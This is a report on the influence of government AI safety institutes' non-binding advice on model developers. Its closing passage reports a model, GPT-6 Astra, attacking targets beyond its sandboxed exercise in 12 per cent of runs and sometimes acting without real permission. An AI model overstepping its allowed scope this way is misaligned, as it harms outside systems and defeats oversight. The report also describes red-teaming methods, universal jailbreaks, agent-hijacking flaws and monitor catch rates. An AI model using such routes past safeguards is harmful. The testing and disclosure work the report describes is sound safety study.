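# How Much Influence Non-Binding Technical Advice from AI Safety Institutes Has

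## What AI safety institutes do and what counts as influence

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own that month. Their staff measure what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack, and how well its developer's protections stop people from misusing it. They share the results with the developer, their own government and sometimes the public.

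AI safety institutes mostly give non-binding advice, meaning findings or recommendations that the recipient may lawfully ignore. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have been getting such advice for about three years. People disagree about how much it has changed the companies' products or the law, partly because they count different things as influence.

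### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street, and they told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times feature. The government had little AI expertise of its own. When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June to chair its AI taskforce, which the OECD says had operated since April, the responsible ministry employed one AI researcher, he wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). That November, at a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the research and testing, while the ministry kept the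 job of finding uses for AI in public services, according to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023).

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) gives three reasons for a government to do this testing. Developers tested their own models without a common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and tests related to national security required secret knowledge that only a state holds. The department gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public on a voluntary basis.

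It also said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Ministers hoped that the tests would help companies and governments make better decisions, but left those decisions to them.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He promised in the UK government's release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change", but the government also announced there that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the technology department had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test, so the institute's remit changed as well as its name. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government abolished the department and moved the institute to the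 Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, as MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

The official mission of the UK's AI Security Institute is to give governments a scientific understanding of the dangers of advanced AI, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page. The institute's own website also states an aim "to affect how AI is developed", so influencing developers is one of its declared purposes. It has resources to pursue this aim. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that its staff include over a hundred technical experts, and The Star put its government backing at £360 million.

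UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Its access can be interrupted for reasons unrelated to the institute. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned only after 17 days. For now, even ministers can only make requests of developers, as Narayan did in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

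### The American centre, and bodies elsewhere

The US AI Safety Institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Under President Biden, its staff worked on defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It had no regulatory authority and an initial budget of $10 million. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also carried out its first joint evaluation with the British, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These details come from the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*.

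The Trump administration kept the U.S. AI Safety Institute but changed its emphasis. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, but only for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign models for hidden backdoors and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. That last duty makes it partly an advocate for the industry it tests. Lutnick had said "we're not going to regulate it" a few days earlier, according to ETCentric's *Safety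 Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). CAISI then received its third name that autumn, and is now formally the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

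CAISI's access to models has grown, but the organisation has stayed small. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it test models before release, although officials do not block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order the next month encouraged developers to give the government early access but disclaimed any licensing scheme, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted. Congress has not yet established the centre in law, though a House committee advanced a bill to do so in June, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Star put the centre's 2026 funding at about $10 million. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center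 for AI safety* (2026). Its officials were also reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain with a body of this kind. The Star names Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States, and the OECD's list includes South Korea. UK AISI and CAISI have the fullest public record, and most of the evidence about influence concerns them.

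### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation starts with the developer's permission. At Bletchley Park, eleven countries and the leading companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By May 2024, UK AISI had tested one advanced model before its developer released it, according to Hogarth. Institutes want this pre-deployment testing most, because a developer can still change a model easily before the public has it. Individual agreements have since made the general commitment more specific. For example, UK AISI announced one with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. Even with permission, the British testers do not learn how developers train their top models, according to The Star, so they mostly have to judge a system by its behaviour.

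Institutes also run capability tests, which measure what a model could do for someone who used its full abilities. Testers therefore often work with safeguards, the measures a developer adds to prevent misuse, switched off. In December 2026 UK AISI published results from tests in which three OpenAI models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that staff had built with no deliberate way in. Two of them, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that these results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they would be for an ordinary customer. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, and the institute researches whether models do so.

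The institutes test the safeguards themselves by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The New York Times reporter watched a session in London in May 2026. Four testers asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The most serious result of such work is a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests. A developer can block one bad answer fairly easily, but a universal jailbreak also gives an attacker answers that no tester thought to ask for.

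A company needs both sets of results to judge its risk, since weak safeguards matter little if the model lacks dangerous knowledge. The institute's staff send the results privately to the company, which decides how to respond. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the red team. The company might retrain the model to refuse, add a filter that screens its answers, dispute the result, or accept the risk.

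If the developer makes a change, the institute may test again. A change that the institute has retested and found effective is a verified fix. This is much better evidence than the developer's word, because a patch that stops one attack often leaves a close variant working. But a retest takes time, usually with a launch date approaching, and it needs the developer's cooperation, which the developer can refuse under a voluntary arrangement.

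Publication comes last and is often incomplete. The institute may publish its own account, as it did six days after Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026. The developer may also describe the tests in its system card, the report it publishes with a model on capabilities, tests and safeguards. Much is shared only with certain agencies and companies. The business magazine Raconteur found that, at one point, UK AISI had published detailed evaluations of two named models and had tested 22 others without naming them. All 22 proved vulnerable in a total of 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. Institutes have good reason to withhold details, because a full description of a working jailbreak would show readers how to use it. But this also means that outsiders usually cannot match a particular flaw with a particular repair.

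### Findings and recommendations

A finding is what a test showed, such as a flaw or a dangerous capability, while a recommendation is advice on what someone should do about it. UK AISI reported a finding in May 2024 when it announced that the safeguards of leading models were vulnerable to "even basic 'jailbreaks'". The implication for developers was obvious enough, but the institute had not told any of them to do anything.

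Most of its output is like this. Its publications in the spring of 2026 included an evaluation of the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a study of whether models would sabotage safety research. A paper on how users' phrasing affects a model's tendency to flatter them was perhaps the closest to advice. The institute's mandate partly explains this, because a body that is not a regulator and is not responsible for releases has good reason to present evidence without making recommendations. The government similarly said in 2023 that the international scientific report, for which the institute provides the secretariat, "will not make policy or regulatory recommendations".

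CAISI issues more guidance that can be called recommendations. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft practices for measuring "uplift", roughly the extra help that an AI system gives to someone attempting a task. The centre has also written key practices for handling incidents during training and testing. However, these documents are written for the whole industry and do not specify what a particular company should do about a particular model.

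An uptake rate is the share of findings or recommendations that recipients acted on, and it means little unless the reader knows what was counted and by whom. The rate is simple to calculate for recommendations. If an inspector issues twenty and the recipients carry out twelve, it is 60 per cent. Findings are harder to count because the unit is unclear. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying "dozens of vulnerabilities" before release, while Raconteur reports more than 62,000 harmful behaviours across the 22 unnamed models, or about one for every 29 attempts. A single repair might deal with one vulnerability and thousands of behaviours at once, so honest counts of the same repairs could give very different rates.

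The influence of findings about capability is even harder to measure. A patch can't fix the fact that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-built network. OpenAI could respond by strengthening safeguards, giving fewer customers access or delaying the release. Network operators could also respond by improving their defences, but a count of OpenAI's actions would not include those improvements.

Findings sent to governments raise the same difficulty. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* at the end of November 2026 that, in their view, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on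 30 November and called for a G-20 agreement on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The passages he cited contain an assessment but no request, so it is hard to say whether he followed the advice or only found it useful.

### A ladder of influence

It helps to ask how far a piece of advice got. The examples here are invented, and so is Larkfield, the developer in them.

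1. Advice received. An institute tells Larkfield that a universal jailbreak gets its new model to explain how to make nerve agents. Larkfield's safety team thanks the testers, files the report and launches the model as it was.
2. Change made. Larkfield adds a filter against the jailbreak and tells the institute that the problem is solved. Nobody outside the company checks.
3. Fix verified. Larkfield sends the altered model back. The red team spends two weeks on the old attack and every variation it can think of, and none of them works.
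4. Release decision altered. Larkfield had planned to launch on 1 March. With the report in hand, its managers hold the model back until June, or offer it only to laboratories they have vetted.
5. Rule or law altered. Legislators read the institute's published account of the jailbreak and require every developer to test for such attacks before release.

The order is only a rough guide to importance. A filter that works for years may prevent more harm than a one-week launch delay, and legislators may act on a finding that Larkfield itself ignored. The evidence also changes higher in the order. Developers repair flaws in private, but when a repair becomes public, its cause is usually clear because it followed a report of the flaw. Launch dates and laws are public, but they have so many causes that an institute's influence is hard to isolate.

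That share is the advice's counterfactual influence, meaning the part of a change that would not have happened, or not so soon, without it. If Larkfield's own engineers had found the jailbreak a week before the institute did, the verified fix on the third rung would still be real, but the institute would have had almost no influence on it. In a real case, Burnham called for a G-20 agreement straight after the letter and cited it. Narayan had already said in his speech on 12 October, seven weeks earlier, that the prime minister had made AI a central focus of Britain's G-20 presidency. The letter may have sharpened the message or made it more urgent, but it did not start the policy.

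People who have followed the institutes draw four different conclusions about their advice. The most favourable is that testers report security flaws and companies fix them without legal force, much as with bug reports in ordinary software. A more guarded view is that companies will adjust their safeguards on an institute's advice but make their own decisions about whether and when to release a model. Sceptics hold that advice has influence only when the state can compel companies to follow it, and that companies cooperate voluntarily only as long as it suits them. Others think the advice matters most through the laws, technical standards and public warnings that draw on it, rather than through its direct effect on companies.

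## The view that advice works: security flaws reported and fixed

People who think the institutes' advice works compare it to bug reports. A software company usually fixes a security flaw that an outsider reports, because the flaw puts its own customers at risk. On this view, an AI safety institute is a highly skilled outsider with unusually good access, and developers act on its reports because they want their safeguards to work.

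British officials describe the work in much the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in March, the minister, Narayan, said that UK AISI had identified "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. The institute still prefers to work this way. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, it said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and would rather contribute its expertise to standards that the whole industry works out.

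The best evidence for this view comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on 12 September 2025. Each company described what the British and American institutes had found wrong with its systems and how it had responded.

### OpenAI and the British testers

In May 2025 UK AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work covered two products that OpenAI was about to release: GPT-5, its next main model, and ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and carries out tasks for customers. OpenAI meant the testing to be ongoing and not tied to either launch.

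OpenAI gave the testers far more access than customers get, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). They received unreleased prototypes of safeguards and "helpful-only" versions of the models, from which OpenAI had removed certain guardrails. They also saw the internal guidance that defines biological misuse, so they knew which answers OpenAI was trying to prevent. OpenAI uses other AI models to monitor conversations for danger, and the testers could read these monitors' written reasoning. The company switched off some protections so that the testers could examine one component at a time. It also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept banning them.

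In each round of testing, UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it before UK AISI attacked again. The two technical teams met roughly once a week from May through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. When early results pointed to a weak area, OpenAI also built special versions of its systems for further testing.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during these months, and they led to three kinds of fix:

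- Engineering changes to the product. For example, OpenAI corrected a set of configuration errors that let harmful material past its moderation checks.
- Changes to the way OpenAI enforces its policies.
- Further training for its classifiers, the models that screen conversations for prohibited content, on particular weak points.

OpenAI also measured and improved its monitoring system using a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against it.

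These details aren't enough to calculate an uptake rate. OpenAI wrote that "some" reports led to each kind of fix, but it gave no numbers and did not say that every report led to one. It relayed UK AISI's view that the safeguards were "substantially strengthened" over the period. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many warnings while developing it. OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker doing the same and banned the account.

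Because the testers repeatedly returned to the improved system, this is close to a verified fix for the safeguards as a whole, though OpenAI did not say whether UK AISI had retested each repair. OpenAI also had other help, and its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, so UK AISI can take credit for only part of the improvement. Some of the flaws would also have been much harder to find without the testers' special access, and a real attacker might never have found them.

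### CAISI's two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The American case is smaller, but cause and effect are easier to see. CAISI's staff used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built. In July 2025 they attacked the version OpenAI had released and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in a session, and then impersonate the customer on other websites where the customer had logged in.

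CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. It reported this to OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day.

The CyberScoop article *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* (2025) attributes the first, mistaken judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's own text attributes it to CAISI. If CyberScoop is right, OpenAI dismissed a flaw until a government agency proved it wrong, whereas in OpenAI's version the company acted as soon as it had the report.

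A one-day repair is impressive for a voluntary arrangement. However, customers were already using the product, and pre-deployment testing might have prevented their exposure. OpenAI also did not mention a retest, so the case stays at "change made" on the ladder of influence.

### Anthropic's redesign

Anthropic uses a system called Constitutional Classifiers to spot and block jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions of it before the company released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they continued testing after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives five examples of what they found. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses and improved its detection and filtering in response to two others. It was still working on a fourth, a universal jailbreak that the testers had produced with their own automated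 system.

In the last and most important example, the testers developed a sophisticated universal jailbreak that Anthropic's standard detection methods missed. The company wrote that the discovery "prompted us to fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to address the whole class of weakness behind the attack rather than block only that one attack.

The redesign is the strongest evidence of influence in either account. A company might patch a single flaw partly to keep a government partner happy, but a redesign takes engineers away from other work and may introduce new faults, so Anthropic must have thought that the testers had found something seriously wrong. Anthropic also named the discovery as the cause, which companies rarely have a reason to do. However, it did not say which institute found the jailbreak, when, or how the new design performed when the testers attacked it,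 although it continued to give them its latest systems.

Anthropic also thanked the institutes for advice on its broader methods, including what evidence to require for its claims about risk, how to monitor models after release and how quickly to respond to problems. This advice is closer to a recommendation than a bug report. Anthropic called the outside perspective "invaluable" but did not name anything it had changed as a result.

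### What the institutes have said

One objection is that both accounts come from the companies, which chose the cases to describe, and a post about successful cooperation is good publicity. If either company had ignored a report, it probably would not have mentioned it there.

But the institutes have publicly backed the accounts. A day after they appeared, UK AISI published *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025), which referred readers to both accounts and said they explained how the institutes and companies "identify and remediate system vulnerabilities". UK AISI also confirmed that it had received the in-depth access the companies described. The American statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is more direct about cause, saying that the companies had described "concrete security improvements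 made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations".

UK AISI's staff have since made similar claims. Its director, Beaumont, said in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Davies, the head of the red team, said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), that in both collaborations his team had found and reported attacks and worked with the company to fix them. He told a New York Times reporter the following May, in the feature that The Star reprinted, "They actually strengthen their system with us."

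This testimony makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the flaws or the repairs, because the testers knew what they had reported and could see whether it still worked. But the testimony is not an independent audit. UK AISI has to justify its budget and keep its access, so it also benefits from a story of successful cooperation. Praise that appears to come from outside can also rely on the government's own account. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but they cite the technology department's annual report.

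The companies' later behaviour is also evidence that the advice was useful. Neither had to continue, but by May 2026 both had renegotiated their agreements with CAISI and were still working with it, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). They may have valued good relations with Washington as much as the bug reports. Still, a company that thought the testing was useless would have had little reason to give government staff such detailed knowledge of its defences.

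### Whether safeguards have become harder to break

UK AISI also takes its own measurements, which don't depend on what companies choose to disclose. It records how long an expert red-teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The earlier system took 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, while the later one required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

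That is a large improvement, but it comes from only two systems, and UK AISI named neither. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), says the time rose "between model generations", which sounds like an old and a new version from the same company. The institute's report describes the two systems only as leading ones, so some of the improvement could reflect a difference between developers.

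The time needed to break a model can vary widely between developers. Davies said in his talk that his team might need 30 minutes to break one company's latest model and five hours for another's. The subject of the request matters even more. Testers needed about five hours to break one model when they asked about biological misuse, and about 10 minutes when they asked for other kinds of harmful material. The headline comparison therefore comes from one of the areas that companies defend best. Progress has been much slower for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't patch copies it no longer controls, so reporting a flaw in such a model may do little good.

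UK AISI has also looked at why some models resist attacks better than others. With the security company Gray Swan AI, it ran a public competition in which people attacked a range of models, and it compared the results with the models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge. More capable models were barely harder to break, and capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them.

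This supports the favourable view, because it means safeguards improve when companies decide to improve them, and good advice can influence those decisions. UK AISI attributes the recent progress partly to extra layers of defence, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and partly to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Its own testers contributed to both, but nobody has measured how much of the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours the companies would have achieved without the testers.

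The newest figures are more scattered. The government said that the trends report would become a regular publication, but UK AISI had listed no second edition among its posts by November 2026. The institute announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In its most recent published result, Davies's team took six hours in the spring to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This suggests that OpenAI had extended strong protection beyond biology, since harmful requests outside biology had taken 10 minutes on the model in Davies's December talk. The comparison is rough because the models may be different and the New York Times did not say whether the six-hour attack was universal.

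An independent test from July 2026 also found large differences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and the research group found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. It broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

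The two models that held up come from the two companies that described such close work with the institutes in 2025. This could be because the advice works, or because companies that care about safeguards both spend more on them and invite more testers in. Google's model doesn't fit the first explanation well, since UK AISI had also tested Gemini models and had a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

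Still, UK AISI said in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Davies expects attackers to keep improving along with defenders, and thinks "we're a long way from cracking it". The testers had probably become more skilled between the two attempts, which makes the 40-fold figure more impressive. But as attackers improve, a safeguard that takes seven hours to break today may take much less time next year if the developer doesn't update it.

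UK AISI argues that repairs are useful even if every model can still be broken, because they delay misuse. A dangerous capability usually appears first in a few expensive models, and becomes cheap and widespread later. Strong safeguards on those first models give governments and network operators more time to prepare before criminals can easily use the capability.

### Why companies acted on these reports

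The reports were specific. An engineer who receives a working attack can run it, change the system and run it again. That leaves little room to dispute that the problem exists, and the company can act on the report without sharing the institute's general opinions about the dangers of AI.

The testers could write such reports because they had inside access to the systems. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents, lists of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers. It said this helped them concentrate on promising areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". UK AISI also said its evaluations had benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

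Frequent contact also helped. OpenAI held weekly meetings, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases. Both companies concluded that a long collaboration is more useful than a single evaluation. Testers who know a system well find more complicated faults in it.

Perhaps most importantly, the fixes were less disruptive than delaying a launch or withdrawing a product, and neither company mentioned doing either. ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 both came out while UK AISI was testing their safeguards. Even Anthropic's redesign, the most demanding response, did not require the company to stop selling anything. The institutes were also helping the companies improve safeguards they had already decided to build.

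The burden of adding safeguards may also explain part of the unevenness in UK AISI's data. The institute points out that a company can more easily block a category of harmful requests if the category has few legitimate uses. Hardly any customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but plenty of honest programmers ask how attacks on software work, and a strict filter would annoy them. The successes of 2025 are therefore good evidence that companies will act on advice when doing so is easy and in their own interest, but much weaker evidence about advice that would lose a company customers or take up its time.

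### Making bug reports routine

UK AISI has tried to extend the approach to people who have no agreement with a developer. Software companies have long had vulnerability disclosure procedures, in which they tell outsiders where to send reports and how they will handle them. Some also pay for good reports through a "bug bounty". UK AISI worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, on adapting these procedures to AI safeguards in *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), published ten days before the companies' accounts.

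Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* (2025) reports that the two bodies welcomed the bounty programmes OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched. The two bodies advised developers to define clearly what counts as a successful attack, to deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce. Professional Security noted that they drew partly on UK AISI's experience of judging Gray Swan's competition. The advice can't have prompted OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes, which came first, but it may have helped other companies design theirs.

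The NCSC and UK AISI also acknowledged difficulties in the comparison with software. They said that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, that a company with poor basic security should improve that first, and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left several questions open, including how to judge the severity of a flaw without knowing where customers will use the model, and how companies should cooperate when the same attack works on several models.

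Most AI companies still have inadequate policies for receiving reports of security flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks particular to AI. A year later, reporting arrangements were still poor even for the most advanced models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

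UK AISI and CAISI don't have this problem with the companies that have signed agreements. Those companies let them attack the systems and have engineers waiting for the results. Some of the institutes' influence may therefore come from this arrangement, which companies could also offer to a private research group.

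## The view that advice changes safeguards but not release decisions

In accounts published in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described many repairs but no postponed launch. People with a more guarded view of the institutes would expect this, since they argue that companies fix what is easy to fix and release models on their own schedule.

A delay costs far more than a repair like the one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent, because a company that holds back a finished model loses sales while competitors release their own models. A company that patches a filter on an institute's advice hasn't shown that it would also give up a month's revenue by delaying a release.

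Outside testers have no vote on a release either. OpenAI rates each new model under its Preparedness Framework, company rules that sort dangerous abilities into levels, with "Critical" at the top and "High" below it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a model with a known jailbreak can still meet that standard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that the company tries to make finding one take attackers considerable time and effort. When an institute reports such a jailbreak, OpenAI can therefore fix it and weigh the report as evidence, but its rules don't require it to stop the launch.

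If a company rescheduled or narrowed even one launch because of an institute's finding, that would count against this view. OpenAI's 2026 models are a good place to look for such a case, because UK AISI tested them repeatedly and much of what it found is public.

### GPT-5.5: a repair that UK AISI could not check

Both institutes tested GPT-5.5 before its release in spring 2026. OpenAI gave them a version close to the one it would launch, and another that refused fewer requests about hacking. CAISI found that the model beat earlier GPT models on two sets of security tests, though its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed it themselves.

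UK AISI published its results on 30 April, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of the institute's hardest security tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI's system card had listed one success in ten, so the institute may have updated its count. Only Mythos had completed the attack before. The network had no active defenders, and UK AISI thought the result might indicate a danger to small, poorly protected companies.

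The institute then tested the safeguards meant for the public. Its red team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. This is probably the six-hour attack that the New York Times reporter heard about in London. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also notes.

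The repair therefore stays at "change made" on the ladder of influence. OpenAI may have tested it thoroughly, but nobody at the institute could confirm that it worked. The model was already available in ChatGPT and to software developers when The Decoder reported the results. Fixing the configuration and repeating the test would presumably have taken days rather than months. If OpenAI wouldn't wait that long, the guarded view looks right about this launch.

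OpenAI had its own reasons to think the risk acceptable. It rated GPT-5.5 "High" rather than "Critical" because, in the company's tests, the model had failed to produce a complete working attack on well-protected real software. Some outsiders doubted that such tests were enough. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called the evaluations in the system card "pretty thin" and was not confident that they would reveal a new dangerous capability. He still thought the model was safe enough to release, mostly because of how people were reacting to it.

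### GPT-5.6: a jailbreak in every round

OpenAI first offered a preview of its next family of models, GPT-5.6, when the White House had asked the company to limit the model. OpenAI continued testing the safeguards during the preview, and released the models broadly on 9 July 2026.

As in 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them after each set of reports. The testers again had inside access and saw immediately how OpenAI's filters had classified each attempt. In every round up to the launch, they found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. The model appeared to keep its full hacking ability under these jailbreaks, and some kept working throughout long tasks that the model carried out by itself.

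OpenAI wrote that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the particular jailbreaks in UK AISI's reports. It was more definite about four private red-teaming organisations, which had started on 3 June, writing that it had dealt with all their findings before launch. It also reported that the best jailbreak from its own automated search succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts before further repairs and in none afterwards. It published no such figures for UK AISI's jailbreaks.

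UK AISI expected that more testing would uncover similar jailbreaks. OpenAI included this forecast in the system card, promised to continue working with the institute, and released the models the same day.

This is the clearest case for the guarded view. The repeated rounds in effect retested the whole system, which failed each time. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but its testers expected the general weakness to remain. When Anthropic received a similar warning in 2025, it redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

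OpenAI had several arguments for going ahead. Real attackers would not have the testers' inside view, so they would probably need much longer than a few hours. FAR.AI's test that July supports this, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, withstood every attack the group tried. OpenAI also argued that an attacker would have to complete many steps to cause severe harm, and that it could detect and ban the account along the way. However, its monitoring system caught only 80.6 per cent of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set, compared with 94.8 per cent of the biological ones.

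OpenAI's last argument was that it expected a broad release to help defenders more than criminals, because in its tests GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at using them in real attacks. UK AISI's jailbreaks show how easily an attacker could misuse the model, but not how much everyone else would gain from it. A release decision depends on both, and companies judge the benefits themselves.

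### GPT-6 Astra: different answers about the same model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability. UK AISI's findings in the system card concern the danger that the model might do harm without anyone asking it to, rather than the danger of jailbreaks.

The institute had seen reports of AI models attacking real open-source projects, whose code many other programs rely on. It built a simulation to test whether Astra would do the same. The institute gave Astra a very difficult security exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and made it look as if internet access had been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

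Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. UK AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research and found no unprompted sabotage.

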